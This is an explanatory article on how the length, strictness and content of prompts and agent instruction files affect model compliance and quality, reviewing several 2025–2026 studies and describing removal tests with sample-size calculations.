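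### Does the length or layout of the file matter?

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured whether agents obeyed one simple rule to begin every new or modified function with the comment "@tracked". The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small web project, and the whole study covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Agents never wrote the comment when they weren't given the rule.

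The length of the surrounding file made no detectable difference. Agents included the comment in 60.0% of functions with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. Adding a second file that prohibited such comments also made no detectable difference (63.7% without it and 64.1% with it). Moving the rule within the file or splitting the instructions across several files had no clear effect either, but this evidence is weaker and doesn't rule out differences of up to about 6 points.

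The coding task made a much larger difference. Compliance was 71% when agents built a new dashboard page and 45% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to decline during a session, with the odds of including the comment falling by an average of 5.6% for each further function. The decline was irregular and differed between tasks, and McMillan hadn't planned to test for it.

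These results are consistent with the evidence that long lists of rules overload a model. The comment takes up one line, and most of the other instructions in the file were unrelated to it. The results may not extend to rules that require judgement.

No arrangement of the file produced close to full compliance. For a rule this mechanical, a program that checks the code and reports missing comments would be more reliable than a better-placed instruction.

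### Scripted replies in air traffic control

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested five increasingly strict prompts on a task where fixed wording is normal. Nine models played the controller for a recorded private flight around San Francisco Bay, answering the pilot's 36 messages in turn. Every prompt included the same short guide to radio phrasing.

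The researchers compared the replies with the real controller's words using ROUGE-L. This score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The table gives the scores for prompts that also included a transcript of another flight as an example. In one version of the test, the conversation contained the model's own earlier replies, and in the other, they replaced these replies with the real controller's words.

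| Prompt | With the model's own replies | With the real controller's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Local conditions added | 0.243 | 0.230 |
| Priorities added | 0.243 | 0.224 |
| Strict rules and list of frequencies | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| Strict rules and scripted replies | 0.159 | 0.224 |

The three light prompts did equally well, and the strictest did much worse. Ghazanfari and colleagues found that models given the strictest prompt often kept answering "Roger." Each of these replies became part of the conversation and made another more likely. Replacing the models' replies with the real ones stopped the repetition and restored most of the lost score.

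The wording of the strictest prompt also suggests a simpler cause. It requires the reply "Roger." to more than a dozen kinds of message, including a pilot's confirmation of an instruction to stay at or below 1,400 feet. At that point in the real flight, the controller ended radar service and told the pilot to contact the next tower, so a model that obeyed the prompt would get this turn wrong.

The prompt also contradicts itself. After the pilot says "Ident", one rule requires "Roger." and another requires permission to enter controlled airspace. The experiment is good evidence that a faulty script does harm, but weak evidence that specificity does.

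ROUGE-L also misses much of what matters in this task. "Contact Hayward Tower, 118.3" shares most of its words with the correct "Contact Hayward Tower, 120.2", but would send the pilot to Oakland's frequency. A safe instruction can also score badly because the real controller phrased it differently.

The researchers had GPT-5.5 rate the content of 4,500 of the replies that best matched the real ones. The average rating was about 4.1 out of 5 for using the aircraft's callsign but only 2.1 for giving the operationally correct instruction. A human expert who rated 180 of the replies scored them about a point higher, but also rated correctness lowest. The expert could see GPT-5.5's ratings, which may have increased the agreement.

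Adding the example transcript raised ROUGE-L for eight of the nine models but barely changed the overall rating from GPT-5.5. The transcript apparently made the replies sound more like a controller's without improving the decisions in them. ROUGE-L and GPT-5.5 ranked the models similarly (correlation 0.93) but agreed less on individual replies (about 0.5). Neither correlation shows that ROUGE-L ranks prompts correctly.

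### The claim of a universal optimum

Mikinka (2025), in *Universal Conditional Logic*, claims that there is a single best level of detail. The paper gives each prompt a specification level S between 0 and 1, and predicts the quality Q of its answers:

Q = S / 0.509, if S is at most 0.509

Q = 1 − 4(S − 0.509)², if S is above 0.509

Quality should therefore rise steadily to a maximum at 0.509 and then fall at an increasing rate. Mikinka compared this formula with results from eleven models, using five prompts for turning mathematical notation into text that a computer can read aloud.

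| Prompt version | Specification level | Predicted quality | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.30 | 59% | 73% |
| V2 | 0.40 | 78% | 2% |
| V3 | 0.38 | 75% | 86% |
| V4 | 0.35 | 69% | 91% |
| V4.1 | 0.35 | 69% | 100% |

All five prompts are below the supposed optimum, so the data can't show that quality peaks at 0.509 or falls beyond it. Among these prompts, the two best were at 0.35, although the formula predicts better results at 0.38 and 0.40. The mathematics doesn't determine the 0.509 figure either, because the two parts of the formula would meet at any threshold.

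V2's level of detail is also below the threshold, even though V2 is meant to show the danger of too much detail. Its 2% isn't comparable with the other scores because Mikinka reports the share of correct answers for V2, but the share of answers in valid JSON, a standard data format, for the others. V2 scored 84% on valid JSON. Its low rate of correct answers is still a serious failure, but it comes from one prompt and may have causes other than length.

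The last two versions show that the choice of instruction matters, which a single number for specification level doesn't capture. V4.1 is V4 with an added instruction to output only JSON. Both have the same specification level, but the share of valid answers rose from 91% to 100%, and one model that had failed with every earlier version began to work.

Developers are better off ignoring the threshold. The paper gives no procedure for measuring S, so they can't tell where a new prompt would fall. Mikinka also acknowledges that other subjects may need new estimates, which undermines the claim that the threshold is universal.

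### Searching for the best set of requirements

A better approach is to choose requirements by testing them. Yang and colleagues built a program that does this for a task with 20 known requirements:

1. It treats each requirement as a yes-or-no choice about whether to include it. With 20 requirements, there are 2²⁰ possible prompts, or just over a million.
2. It builds a prompt from one set of choices and runs it on 30 sample inputs.
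3. It checks the answers against all 20 requirements, including those the prompt leaves out, and averages the results into one score.
4. It compares the choices behind the better and worse scores, then proposes a new set that resembles the better ones.
5. After trying nine prompts, it keeps the one with the highest score. The researchers then test that prompt on new inputs.

The program needs to score every requirement, including those not stated in the prompt, because otherwise it could improve its score by deleting the ones the model often fails to meet. When every requirement is scored, deleting one is worthwhile only if the model meets it anyway, or if the deletion improves results on the others enough to make up for the loss.

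The researchers started from prompts that stated 19 requirements and used Llama 3.3 70B, a model that struggles with long lists.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 75.4% | 77.3% | 342 | 187 |
| Travel advice | 80.3% | 81.0% | 299 | 170 |
| Product descriptions | 83.5% | 92.2% | 303 | 147 |

Accuracy rose by 3.8 points on average, mostly because of the product description task. The gains on the other two tasks are small compared with the variation between prompts. Yang and colleagues report that the prompts became 41–45% shorter, although the token counts above give 43–51%. The program dropped 77% of format requirements, which models often meet without being told.

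Another program also improved the prompts, using the same checks to reword and reorganise them. It grouped related requirements, put them in a more logical order, and raised accuracy by 5.8 points. OpenAI's prompt optimiser, which rewrote the prompts without testing them, made them two to four times as long and raised accuracy by less than a point on average.

A longer prompt sometimes works better than the shortest one. The search cut a real prompt about building websites from 431 tokens to 121 and raised accuracy from 44.1% to 47.4%. The reworded version was the most accurate, reaching 53.5% with 654 tokens, and OpenAI's version reached 50.4% with 1,158.

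The search also gives every requirement equal weight. A travel assistant could score higher by improving on two style rules while getting worse at leaving out dangerous activities. Developers can avoid this by giving serious requirements more weight or preventing the program from dropping them.

### Testing a prompt by removing one instruction at a time

Removal tests apply the same idea without an automatic search. Gloaguen and colleagues ran one on whole sections of the instruction files, using GPT-5.2:

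| File | New tasks solved | Cost per new task | SWE-bench Lite solved | Cost per SWE-bench task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 68.1% | $0.47 | 54.4% | $0.33 |
| Without advice on testing | 66.7% | $0.37 | 57.7% | $0.28 |
| Without the overview | 62.3% | $0.40 | 54.2% | $0.30 |
| Without advice on tools | 63.8% | $0.48 | 53.7% | $0.27 |

Removing the advice on testing reduced cost by 21% and 16%. None of the removals changed success significantly, but that doesn't prove the sections were useless. Removing the overview lowered success on the new tasks by almost 6 points, and a larger experiment might show that this loss was real.

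A developer can test individual instructions in a similar way:

1. List everything that a good answer must do, including requirements that the prompt doesn't state. Write a check for each, using a program where possible.
2. Collect realistic inputs. Include some that trigger each conditional rule, such as trips abroad for a rule about visas.
3. Run the complete prompt several times on every input, with the model and settings that the product will use.
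4. Remove one instruction and repeat the runs. Check the answers against the whole list, and record the cost and delay.
5. Restore the instruction if the answers get worse in a way that matters. Otherwise leave it out, and test the next instruction on the shortened prompt.
6. Compare the final prompt with the original on inputs that played no part in these decisions.

Working from the shortened prompt in step 5 guards against deleting every copy of a duplicated instruction. If two instructions both ask for a weather warning, removing either one alone will change nothing, so a developer who tested each removal against the original prompt might delete both.

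The number of answers needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that the model meets a requirement with probability p₁ when the prompt states it and p₂ when it doesn't. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

It takes about 20 answers per prompt version to detect a drop from 95% to 60%, but about 200 to detect a drop from 90% to 80%. These estimates assume independent answers, so 200 different inputs are more informative than ten inputs run 20 times each.

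Some apparent effects will be due to chance. If a developer tests 20 useless instructions at the 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to matter. Retesting any surprising result on new inputs removes most of these false positives.

The inputs must also be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes. In Khatri's experiment, six of the 15 tasks given to both agents had mixed results for only one agent. The other agent either always solved or always failed each of those tasks, so its results revealed little about the instructions. Inputs chosen for one model may therefore need replacing when the developer switches to another.

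It makes sense to keep a safety instruction even if removing it seems harmless in a test, because the test can miss rare but serious failures. If a model without the instruction suggests a dangerous activity once in 1,000 answers, a test with 200 answers will miss the problem about 82% of the time. Keeping the instruction also adds almost nothing to the cost if it is cached.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

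The companies' guides can suggest what to remove first. They are advice rather than evidence, and each piece of advice applies to particular models.

OpenAI advises against prescribing steps for GPT-5.5, but for coding agents it tells developers to be explicit about testing, the criteria for accepting the work, and when the agent should continue or ask for help. Products that talk to customers may also need instructions about personality, warmth and formatting.

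Anthropic distinguishes between a prompt for one request and general context, which accompanies many requests and can't be as specific. The large cut to Claude Code's system prompt was a cut to general context. Coding evaluations showed no loss after the cut, but they may have the same limitation as the tests of instruction files, since deleting rules about style or communication might not affect whether code works.

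Anthropic's *提示 Claude Fable 5*, the Chinese edition of its guide to prompting that model, says that moving from an older model is a good time to reassess which instructions, tools and safeguards are still necessary. It also says the new model can solve complex problems on the first attempt when they are clearly specified.

Detail about the job is still important in Anthropic's advice. *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* points out that the longer the work is, the more unsettled questions the model may have to guess about. In its author's experience, the quality of the model's work depended on how well they could clarify these questions. Planning doesn't reveal all of them, because some appear only once the work is under way.

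Prescribed steps are therefore an obvious first candidate for a removal test in GPT-5.5 prompts. In prompts for recent Claude models, the first candidates are rules that a developer wrote to correct an older model's mistakes.
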